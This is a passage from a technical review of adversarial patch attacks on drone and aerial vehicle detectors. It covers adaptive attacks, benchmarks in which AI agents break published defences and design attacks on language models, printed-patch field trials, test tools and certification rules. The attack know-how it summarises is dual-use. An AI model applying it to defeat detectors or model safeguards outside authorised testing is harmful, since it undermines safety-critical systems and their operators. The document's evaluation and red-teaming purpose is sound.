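Pathak and colleagues computed their patches on undefended detectors and report no adaptive attack. They warn that patterns unlike the textures used in training will probably escape the filter, so an attacker could start with those. The autoencoder is also an ordinary neural network that gradients can pass through, so it lacks the obstacle that may have protected PAD. The 59% success rate applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, and the filter and detector still need to be attacked together.

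### Adaptive attacks built by AI agents

Skipping adaptive tests used to be easier to excuse, because each defence needs its own attack and someone skilled enough to build it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents can build these attacks by giving them the code of published classifier defences and asking them to produce attacked images. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

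The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version that Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 87% and 37%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

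An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the agent may have failed to get the code working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran only 31 of the 51 real defences in the form an attack requires, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. People also had trouble running research code. Of 211 papers with public code, Carlini and colleagues could run the defences from only 46.

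A successful attack is more informative than a failed one, but it also needs checking. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so breaking their copy of a defence does not prove that the original would fail. The benchmark also contains no detectors, patches or aerial images. An agent attacking a drone filter would have to handle many boxes per image and produce a patch that works from different heights and angles.

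In the earlier tests, the agents' attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough to make such attempts routine. A developer could run several agents against a new filter before publishing it, and an operator could ask a supplier for runnable code and do the same. Attackers who obtain the code can use the same agents. An agent could do much of the work of an adaptive test for a small filter like the one by Pathak and colleagues, but computing time would remain the main obstacle for PAD, since one pass over the 780 training images from the side street would take six and a half hours on a single machine.

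## Trials with printed patches and in simulation

Most patch tests happen entirely on a computer. A program pastes the pattern into a photograph, so the detector receives almost exactly the colours that the attacker computed. An attacker on the ground has to print the pattern, and the printing, the weather and the camera all change it. A physical trial measures how much of the attack survives these changes. It can also alter the ranking of defences, as happened with pedestrian filters when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches.

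### What changes between the file and the camera

Printing changes a patch's colours. How much they change depends on the paper, the printer and the ink, according to Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*. Sun, shade and glare alter the colours again.

The higher the camera, the less detail of the pattern reaches the detector. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 150 metres of ground, a sheet 1.2 metres wide spans about 15 pixels, however finely the attacker printed it. At half the height, it spans about 31 pixels. Tilting the camera by 45° shortens a flat roof pattern to 71% of its length in one direction. If the car moves at 10 metres per second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the pattern also smears across 10 centimetres, which is slightly more than one pixel at the original height.

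### Three cars at 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues printed roof patches of 1.19 by 0.84 metres and fixed them to a grey, a white and a blue car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. In some side-street runs, they instead laid three strips, each 3.2 metres long, around the car. The side-street videos have 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without, and the car-park videos have 1,084 with and 1,042 without.

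The team divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without the patch. A ratio of 0.25 means the car kept a quarter of its score. The table compares these ratios with the share of the score that cars kept in the digital tests.

| Scene and position of the patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, around the car | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
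| Car park, on the roof | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

On the side street, the roof patch's six printed results average 0.27, slightly better for the attacker than the digital figure. The strips around the car were more effective than the roof patch in the digital test but less effective outdoors. In the car park, the roof patch worked well on the blue car and poorly on the white one. If the white car scored about 0.9 without a patch, as cars in one of the team's example frames did, it would have averaged about 0.67 with one, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have found it in most frames.

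Du and colleagues also calculate a normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector finds the patched car, divided by the share in which it finds the same car without a patch. The rate depends on the threshold. In one frame, two patched cars scored 0.315 and 0.396, so the detector would miss both at a threshold of 0.5 and find both at 0.3. The team's curves show clear differences between the three cars at the same threshold.

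The reason for these differences is unclear. In the car park, the blue car stood in the shade and the other two in the sun, so either the paint or the light could explain the result. The team could not test every combination because flights needed aviation approval and staff. The trial also favoured the attacker, because the team computed the patches for the detector under test, using images of the same two places. The car-park images used to compute the patches all came from a height of 60 metres. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the patches would work at an unfamiliar site or height.

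### How much of the effect came from the pattern?

Du and colleagues printed only optimised patches, without a random pattern for comparison. In their digital tests, random patches lowered objectness by 51% in the car park and 29% on the side street. The printed patches in the car park lowered it by 25% for the white car and 49% for the grey one, less than random patches did digitally, so covering part of the roof could explain the whole effect on these two cars. On the side street, the printed roof patches lowered objectness by 66% to 80%, far more than random patches did digitally, so the pattern probably mattered there.

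*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, published in June 2026, adds digital results but no second field trial. The physical results in its table are credited to Du and colleagues and include the same eleven ratios. Its totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames are the sums of Du and colleagues' frame counts.

The new digital tests use a YOLOv3 detector and the side-street images. mAP fell from 56.2 on clean images to 20.0 with a random roof patch and 6.0 with an optimised one, so the random patch caused almost three quarters of the loss that the optimised patch did. A random patch barely affected the ARMOR car-park detector, which had been trained on images of its own site.

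The 2026 study suggests why strips around a car work better in digital images than outdoors. The strips disrupt the detector's use of the surrounding road, shadows and markings. A program can place them exactly, but outdoors a small placement error or a change in viewing angle shifts them relative to the car. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

The study also tested whether simulating weather while computing a patch helps an attacker, and the result depended on the measure. Patches computed without simulated weather lowered objectness more, and the study concludes that the simulation has no benefit. But patches computed with it lowered mAP further in all six comparisons, for example to 4.1 instead of 6.0 for the roof patch. Du and colleagues found no benefit from simulated weather under either kind of score. The evidence is too mixed for a defender to assume that simulating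 weather makes a patch weaker.

### Tests with model aircraft

Lian and colleagues used aircraft as targets in their 2022 benchmark and, for the digital tests, set each detector's performance on clean images to 100%. Patches computed for the detector under test and placed on the aircraft reduced AP to 6% for YOLOv2, but only to 59–84% for YOLOv3 and the five versions of YOLOv5. For seven of the ten detectors, a patch beside the aircraft reduced performance more than one on it. The outdoor results for cars give reason to doubt that patches beside the aircraft would also be more effective in a real flight.

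The team then added physical conditions in two experiments. In the first, they photographed patches and pasted the photographs into public aerial images. This test included the camera's effect on the colours but no flight. The detection scores of some aircraft fell to zero. In the second, they placed patches with model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. They report that the attack worked on most targets, but support this with example images instead of a detection rate.

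Scale models make such tests much cheaper. A model at one hundredth of full size, seen from 1 metre, fills as much of the image as a real aircraft seen from 100 metres, so the pattern covers the same number of pixels. But the light passes through only 1 metre of air, and the camera does not shake as it would on a drone. These experiments are evidence that the patterns can still work after printing or photography, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform in haze, vibration and sunlight at full scale.

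### A desert trial in which every patch failed

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues from RAND and Georgetown University report that printed patches failed. They fixed patches of up to 1.2 by 1.2 metres to a Jeep in the Californian desert and laid others along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at about 120 metres. Across 22 video sequences, some filmed without patches, they did not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended.

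The same attack had worked in digital tests. For a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COWC, the larger digital patch lowered mAP from 0.45 to 0.00, while a random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.27. Patches also caused false detections in close-up phone photographs of the prints, and a patch worked when the team pasted it digitally into the desert images. These checks make a simple programming error unlikely and suggest that the flight conditions caused the failure.

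The team considers scale the most likely cause. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, so it would measure 48 metres across on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. The successful satellite-image attacks therefore assumed a patch far larger than anything that fits on a car. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

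The attack also had a different aim from that of Du and colleagues, who computed their patches to lower objectness. Hartnett and colleagues maximised the detector's total error, which mostly produced false boxes on the patch. For a detector trained on photographs from a low-flying drone, the larger digital patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73, so even the digital version hid few vehicles. The outdoor failure is therefore weak evidence about attacks designed to hide a car.

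The detector trained on satellite images had an mAP of only 0.05 on clean images, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public competition on the same data. Hartnett and colleagues chose lightly trained detectors because they expect many operators to use them. This choice makes the trial more realistic for those operators, but it also makes an attack's effect harder to measure, because the detector already makes so many mistakes without one.

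They conclude that printed patches are not an immediate threat to overhead detectors, but do not claim that every such attack would fail. They also argue that an optimised patch deserves attention only if it works at least about as well as ordinary camouflage or a decoy. Neither they nor Du and colleagues made this comparison outdoors. Testing a plain sheet, a random print and an optimised print of the same size would show whether optimising the patch helps the attacker.

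### PADetBench and controlled simulation

Outdoor trials rarely allow an exact comparison, because the sun, the car and the camera move between filming with a patch and filming without one. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *PADetBench* by using CARLA, a driving simulator. Their program can render the same vehicle in the same place, with the same sun and camera position, and change only the pattern on its surface.

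For each attack, they produced 7,200 images by combining 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 2 camera elevations, 8 horizontal directions, 5 distances and 3 locations. The main experiments on vehicles and people cover 20 attacks, which make 24 groups of images when added to two clean sets and two sets with random noise. They ran 48 detectors on each group in one overall test and six smaller tests of individual conditions, for 24 × 48 × 7 = 8,064 evaluations. A revised version adds traffic signs and raises the totals to 23 attacks and 8,256 evaluations.

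The main score is the attack success rate, which is the relative loss of recall. If a detector finds 90% of clean vehicles and 45% of attacked ones, the rate is 50%. Average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for people. The team thinks this is probably because many attacks on vehicles take the three-dimensional shape into account, while most attacks on people use flat patches that work only from certain angles. A car roof seen from directly above is a nearly ideal surface for a flat patch, so the weak results on people may understate the danger to an aerial detector.

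Success rates for individual attacks on vehicles ranged from below 20% to above 70%. Most attacks worked poorly against newer detectors, including recent YOLO models. But the team reused patterns from earlier attacks without recomputing them for each of the 48 detectors, so the results mainly measure resistance to transfer attacks.

Many attacks also did less damage than their developers had reported. The team says this may be due to newer detectors or a wider range of conditions. Because both changed, the gap does not isolate how much effectiveness attacks lose when they move from digital images to a physical or simulated scene.

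In simulation, CARLA applies the pattern as a digital texture, so the test leaves out the printer's colour errors, creases in the paper and dust on the roof. The scenes come from a driving simulator and contain few of the small, crowded vehicles typical of aerial images. The 7,200 images are also a narrow sample, since they show only three objects in three places. *PADetBench* is most useful for finding which condition weakens an attack, and a field trial can then test whether the same condition matters outdoors.

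### Why a weak attack is not a strong detector

The two field trials with opposite results differ in height, detector, site, the aim of the attack and how the patches were prepared, so it is unclear which difference decided the outcome. Du and colleagues randomly varied the size, angle, brightness and contrast of their patches during optimisation, while Hartnett and colleagues varied only size, and for only one patch. That patch also failed, so random scaling alone was not enough. Their trial does not show what a better-prepared attacker could achieve.

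After a patch fails at 120 metres, such an attacker can photograph the print from a drone, measure how its colours and size have changed, compute a new patch for those conditions and repeat the trial. Shrestha and colleagues vary the printed colours at random during optimisation instead of adjusting them to one printer, but their tests are digital, so the benefit outdoors is unproven. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that making a patch that works in a wide range of conditions would remain very difficult even with far more resources. An attacker who only needs to hide one car from one regular flight has an easier task.

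Ordinary computational choices can also make an attack look weak. In the 2026 study, changing the setting that controls a patch's smoothness changed its average effect on objectness from 33% to 81%, with the same detector and images. A team that tested only the worst setting could mistake a poor patch for a robust detector. ARMOR's printed-patch test showed that transfer attacks can also survive printing.

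### What 30 trials can establish

Even a well-prepared trial may be too small to support a strong claim. Suppose a defended detector finds the patched car in all of 30 independent runs. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only miss rates above 9.5%, so the detector might still miss one patched car in eleven.

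For n trials without a miss, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Independent trials, no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 1,084 car-park frames with patches are not independent trials, because they cover only about 43 seconds at 25 frames per second, and neighbouring frames show the same cars in almost the same light. If a defended detector found the cars in every frame, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.3% if each frame counted as an independent trial, but 63% if each of the three cars did. The second figure better reflects the evidence, because a fourth car could have a different colour, roof shape or print.

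The same caution applies when the attack fails. The 22 desert sequences show one Jeep at one site, so they are not independent trials. Even if they were, and all had contained a patch, the attack could still succeed up to 13% of the time.

To get 30 independent results, a test team would need to vary the cars, prints, days and flights. The limit would still apply only to patches and conditions like those in the trial. If all 30 flights used the same pattern, an attacker could compute a different pattern with a much higher success rate.

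## What test programmes and certification guidance ask for

The US defence department gives away software that developers can use to attack a detector before delivering it, so they no longer have to write the attacks from scratch. DARPA, its research agency, has finished one programme on defences and begun another in which teams attack working vehicles and drones. Civil regulators treat the same detectors mainly as a safety problem, and worry more about fog and unfamiliar runways than about printed patterns meant to fool them.

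### Shared tools for defence testers

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing AI models. According to *CDAO JATIC*, an account by Kitware, a contractor on the programme, JATIC was needed because each defence project had been building its own test tools, with few guarantees that they were mature or would work together.

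JATIC's tools share an interface called MAITE, which standardises how a test program receives a model, a set of images and a metric. Once a tester has wrapped a drone detector for MAITE, other tools that follow the interface can use it too. In MAITE, an attack is an "augmentation", a program that changes the images before the detector receives them. A simulation of sensor noise could be added in the same way, so a team could test for bad weather and for attacks with the same detector, images and metric. The tools listed by CDAO (2024) include Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit for realistic image damage, and Armory and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) for attacks.

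ART contains many more methods than a defence tester is likely to need, so IBM made HEART (Hardened Extensions of the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit), which offers a selection of ART's attacks and defences through the MAITE interface. HEART's introduction sorts the methods by whether someone could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make and how much the attacker knows about the model.

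The tools produce scores, but the tester has to decide which scores are good enough. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* includes six questions to help a project team assess its own testing, such as whether the metrics suit the task and whether the team monitors the system after deployment. None of the questions mentions an attacker or gives a threshold.

### A worked example with five drone images

HEART's *Drone Object Detection (DoD) Tutorial* shows beginners how to use the library. In it, a fictional test engineer attacks a drone's detector, adds a defence and attacks again. The tutorial's scores are not official test results, but the example is useful because a real evaluation could easily repeat its shortcuts.

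In HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, an engineer resizes five VisDrone images to 800 by 800 pixels and runs a DETR detector on them. In the first part, her reference boxes are the detector's own detections with a confidence above 0.9, not the boxes people drew for VisDrone, so the mAP on the unattacked images is 1.

This score of 1 was almost guaranteed, because every reference box is one of the detector's own boxes and ranks above all the less confident boxes of its class. If an image contains 20 cars and the detector finds five of them with high confidence, those five become the reference and the other 15 are ignored. A false detection with a confidence of 0.95 would count as correct. The classes in the printed result include skis, snowboard and mobile phone, which are unlikely in a street seen from above. Those may all come from low-confidence boxes, but the score would be 1 even if they did not.

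Calculated this way, mAP measures how much an attack changes the detector's output. This is reasonable when the images are unlabelled, but the score cannot show how well the detector finds vehicles, before or after the attack.

The attack in the second part of HEART's *DoD Tutorial* is PGD with a single step. The step size is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. This is only a third of the permitted change of 0.03, but mAP still falls from 1 to 0.085. In the example images, the detector misses real objects, detects people where there are none, and labels signs and trucks as snowboards.

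The tutorial's closing part describes PGD as the most powerful white-box attack and says that it helped the engineer understand the worst case. But one step of PGD is far from the worst case, and the tutorial partly acknowledges this by advising her to tune the settings later. The attack also targets only the classification part of the detector's loss, so it isn't directly optimised to move the bounding boxes.

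### What the JPEG score measures

The third part of HEART's *DoD Tutorial* tests a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG at quality 25 out of 100 before the detector receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of a faint perturbation. The tutorial reports that mAP under attack rises from 0.085 to 0.274 with this defence.

The engineer computed the attack on the detector without compression. According to the tutorial, she would ideally attack the detector and the compression together, but the software cannot pass gradients back through the compression step. The attacker in this test therefore knows the detector but nothing about the defence, so the score of 0.274 is little guide to performance under an adaptive attack.

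The score is also hard to interpret because the tutorial gives no mAP for compressed images without an attack. Strong compression blurs small vehicles, so some of the gap between 0.274 and 1 may come from the defence itself. Running the same program on the clean images would show how much.

The second part of the printed code also overwrites the original detections with those on the attacked images, and the third part then uses them as its reference boxes. If a reader runs the code in the printed order, it compares the defended detector with what the undefended one reported on attacked images, so the result cannot be compared with 0.085. The tutorial's notebook may handle this differently, but anyone who copies the printed code should first check where the reference boxes come from.

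The tutorial then considers an attacker who knows about the compression, a case that many published defences don't account for. Such an attacker can switch to a patch, whose strong local pattern survives compression better. The engineer computes a round patch 50 pixels wide, about 0.3% of the image, and places it in the top left corner of one image. She concludes that a defence that works against one attack can still fail against another. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* adds in its closing part that JPEG compression only mitigates attacks and offers no mathematical guarantee.

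This patch attack is more useful as a lesson than as a test. The engineer again computes the patch on the undefended detector and judges the result by eye, without measuring mAP. The printed code also draws boxes computed before the patch was added, so a tester using it would still have to run the defended detector on the patched image. Nobody on the ground can keep a patch in the corner of a drone's image while the drone moves. A test for an aerial detector would put the patch on a vehicle and include the compression when computing it.

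### GARD and the Armory testbed

Much of this software comes from DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the agency wanted to fix defences that worked only against particular attacks and evaluations that relied on simple measures with little relevance to security. GARD's research teams developed ART further and released APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches. Google contributed practice defences, or "test dummies", for researchers to try their attacks on.

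The programme's testbed is Armory, which runs a defence against known attacks in a fixed scenario. DARPA (2021) explains that researchers can change the scenario and repeat the test, so results do not depend on one team's set-up. Some scenarios use the CARLA simulator. For one that tests pedestrian tracking, Armory's developers put green screens into the scenes and recorded the lighting, so that a program can insert a patch and shade it like a printed one.

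Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* include simulated overhead views. The table shows results for two patch attacks on 20 images. "Missed" is the share of objects the detector did not detect, and the arrows go from results on clean images to results on attacked images.

| Input | Defence | Attack | mAP | Missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | None | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 → 0.05 | 29% → 80% | 3.1 → 56.1 |
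| Colour | None | Robust DPatch | 0.65 → 0.43 | 29% → 40% | 3.1 → 16.9 |
| Colour | JPEG | Robust DPatch | 0.59 → 0.40 | 43% → 52% | 1.7 → 9.0 |
| Colour and depth | None | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 → 0.14 | 29% → 56% | 2.9 → 29.5 |
| Colour and depth | Defended | Adversarial Patch | 0.70 → 0.16 | 28% → 51% | 1.9 → 25.7 |

Under the Robust DPatch attack, JPEG compression slightly lowered the detector's mAP, from 0.43 to 0.40, and raised the share of missed objects from 40% to 52%, although it removed almost half of the false boxes. For an operator worried about hidden vehicles, the defence made matters worse. Reporting only relative losses would conceal this, because the attack reduced mAP by 34% without compression and by 32% with it.

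The table has no row for the stronger attack against JPEG on colour images, which would be the strongest test of the defence. Armory's developers left it out because their compression step is not fully differentiable, the same problem that limited the HEART tutorial.

Adding a depth sensor gave modest protection. Under the stronger attack, mAP was 0.14 with the sensor and 0.05 without it, even though the attacker could also alter the depth readings by up to 3 metres. The same attack did much less damage to the street-level detector in a comparable run, where mAP fell from 0.76 to 0.54. This suggests overhead views may be easier to attack, but the scenes and the clean performance also differ. Each test used 20 or 31 images, so the smaller differences in these results could be due to chance.

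Armory's older *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*, updated in July 2021, covers two attacks and three patch sizes on 100 real satellite images. The defence lowered mAP on clean images from 0.284 to 0.232. With a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, Masked PGD, the more damaging attack, reduced mAP to 0.071 without the defence and 0.094 with it. The defended detector scored higher than the undefended one in only two of the six combinations of attack and patch size. If the images kept xView's original scale, a patch 75 pixels wide would measure more than 22 metres on the ground, the same problem of scale that Hartnett and colleagues found.

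All these figures are baselines that Armory's developers published for other researchers to improve on, so GARD's best defences may do better. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA calls the programme's defences state of the art and says CDAO has received some of the tools. The article also reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, when the programme was due to wind down, and nothing for 2025.

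Armory continued after the GARD programme ended. In 2023 its developer, Two Six Technologies, copied the code as the starting point for a JATIC version and expected the two versions to diverge radically. The current package is the successor, Armory-library, and the GARD version is no longer being developed. A team that wants to reproduce the old overhead scores may therefore need the old release.

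### SABER and tests of whole systems

GARD tested detectors on stored images. DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete vehicles and drones in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER*, this is because researchers have shown attacks mostly under well-controlled conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency concludes that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The mixed results of outdoor patch trials fit that assessment.

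SABER funds a red team, a group authorised to act as the attacker. The team may combine physical changes such as patches and camouflage with attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. For example, it may corrupt a camera's data feed on its way to the detector. Jamming that only cuts a radio link is outside the programme, because the attack must make the AI fail. In an interview in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that earlier assessments focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

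The owners of the tested systems give the red team access to them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers for bidders, also promises details of the vehicles and drones once the exercises have been designed. The red team should therefore know far more than an outsider would, as an adaptive test requires.

The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The second uses a drone with a normal camera and perhaps a thermal one, and the red team tries to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments.

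In slides for bidders, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the programme's main score, the effectiveness of the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the tested system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both normalised, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle averages 10 metres per second without an attack and 6 with one, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 3/1.6, or 1.88. An improved attack that slows the vehicle to 4 metres per second lowers P to 0.4 and raises R by 14%, to 2.14.

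The red team could also reach 2.14 by cutting T from 0.5 to 0.3 and keeping the vehicle at 6 metres per second. R alone is therefore not enough to judge how robust the vehicle is. For the drone, the slides use mission success rate as the defender's measure and failure rate as the attacker's. Dividing failures by successes would make P rise as the attack improves, so the formula makes sense only if both figures are success rates, one with the attack and one without.

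SABER's targets are also for the red team. The first experiment sets a baseline for R, and the third should exceed it by 20%. The tested system does not have to maintain any particular speed or success rate. The programme could therefore reveal serious weaknesses in a drone even if no one had decided in advance which weaknesses would disqualify it.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced the programme in March 2025 and said it was planned to last 24 months. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026, and a copy of an award notice on BidPulsar shows $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin in the same month. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part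 in field tests.

A search found no published SABER results. According to the timetable in the SIGNAL Media interview, the drone exercise starts after four months of planning and nine months on the ground vehicle. If that timetable began with the February contracts, the drone tests would start around March 2027, and any results for an aerial system would come later.

Demand for test tools is growing. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that defence and intelligence agencies were looking for a common evaluation system that also works on classified and disconnected networks. The request includes "gaming resistance" in benchmark design, presumably so that a supplier cannot earn a good score by preparing only for the test.

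### Civil aviation: foreseeable conditions and attackers

An aircraft maker that wants approval for a runway detector has to convince a regulator such as EASA. EASA's main guidance is a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist a crew or work together with one.

EASA asks the applicant to describe the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a runway detector, these could include distances, approach angles, light and weather. The applicant must then show that the training and test data cover this domain, that the trained network is stable when its input changes slightly, and that it still performs acceptably in unusual conditions. Formal methods could provide some of this evidence, which is why EASA took part in the ForMuLA project.

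These duties concern conditions that an engineer can foresee, such as fog. EASA deals with attackers, such as someone who lays a pattern beside the runway, mainly under information security. There, the applicant has to identify threats that could affect safety, including those that machine learning introduces, and show that the countermeasures work.

Airworthiness guidance for large aeroplanes limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability for parts that fail at random, but not reliably for attacks. An attacker who has found a pattern that fools the detector can use it on every approach, so its effect does not average out over flight hours, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often someone will try.

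In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal and a concept paper show applicants what the agency expects, but neither has the force of an adopted rule.

Alongside the regulators, the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, began working jointly on a standard in 2019. Their document, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, is a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. A process standard specifies the steps a manufacturer must carry out and the records it must keep, from collecting the data to verifying the finished system. It can require a robustness test without setting a pass score, because an acceptable score depends on what the aircraft does with the detector's output.

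### Legal duties to test

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same detector to a civilian rescue service, the Act covers that use. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to civil aviation products, but EU lawmakers must take those duties into account when they write aviation rules. EASA's proposal is part of that work.

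For other civilian detectors, the duties depend on the use. A drone system used as a safety component in road traffic management could qualify as high-risk, while one that counts cars for a planning survey probably would not. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure for that level. It treats resilience to errors and faults separately from protection against attackers, and lists adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) among the threats that suppliers must address where appropriate.

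US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. For a detector that selects targets, a patch computed with knowledge of its defences would be an obvious countermeasure to include in the tests. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a detector on a drone used only for surveillance.

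The US Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives testers more detailed advice. It presents developmental testing as a continuum and covers CDAO's frameworks for planning tests.

EASA's concept paper, the AI Act and Directive 3000.09 set no minimum mAP under attack, no minimum certified recall and no maximum miss rate. A threshold alone would not be enough, because the result depends on which attack the tester chooses. If a rule required an mAP of 0.4 under a patch attack, the undefended detector in Armory's overhead scenario would pass against Robust DPatch, which left an mAP of 0.43, and fail against Adversarial Patch, which left 0.05. A usable requirement would also have to state the patch's size and position, what the attacker knows and how much effort the tester must put into finding a stronger patch.
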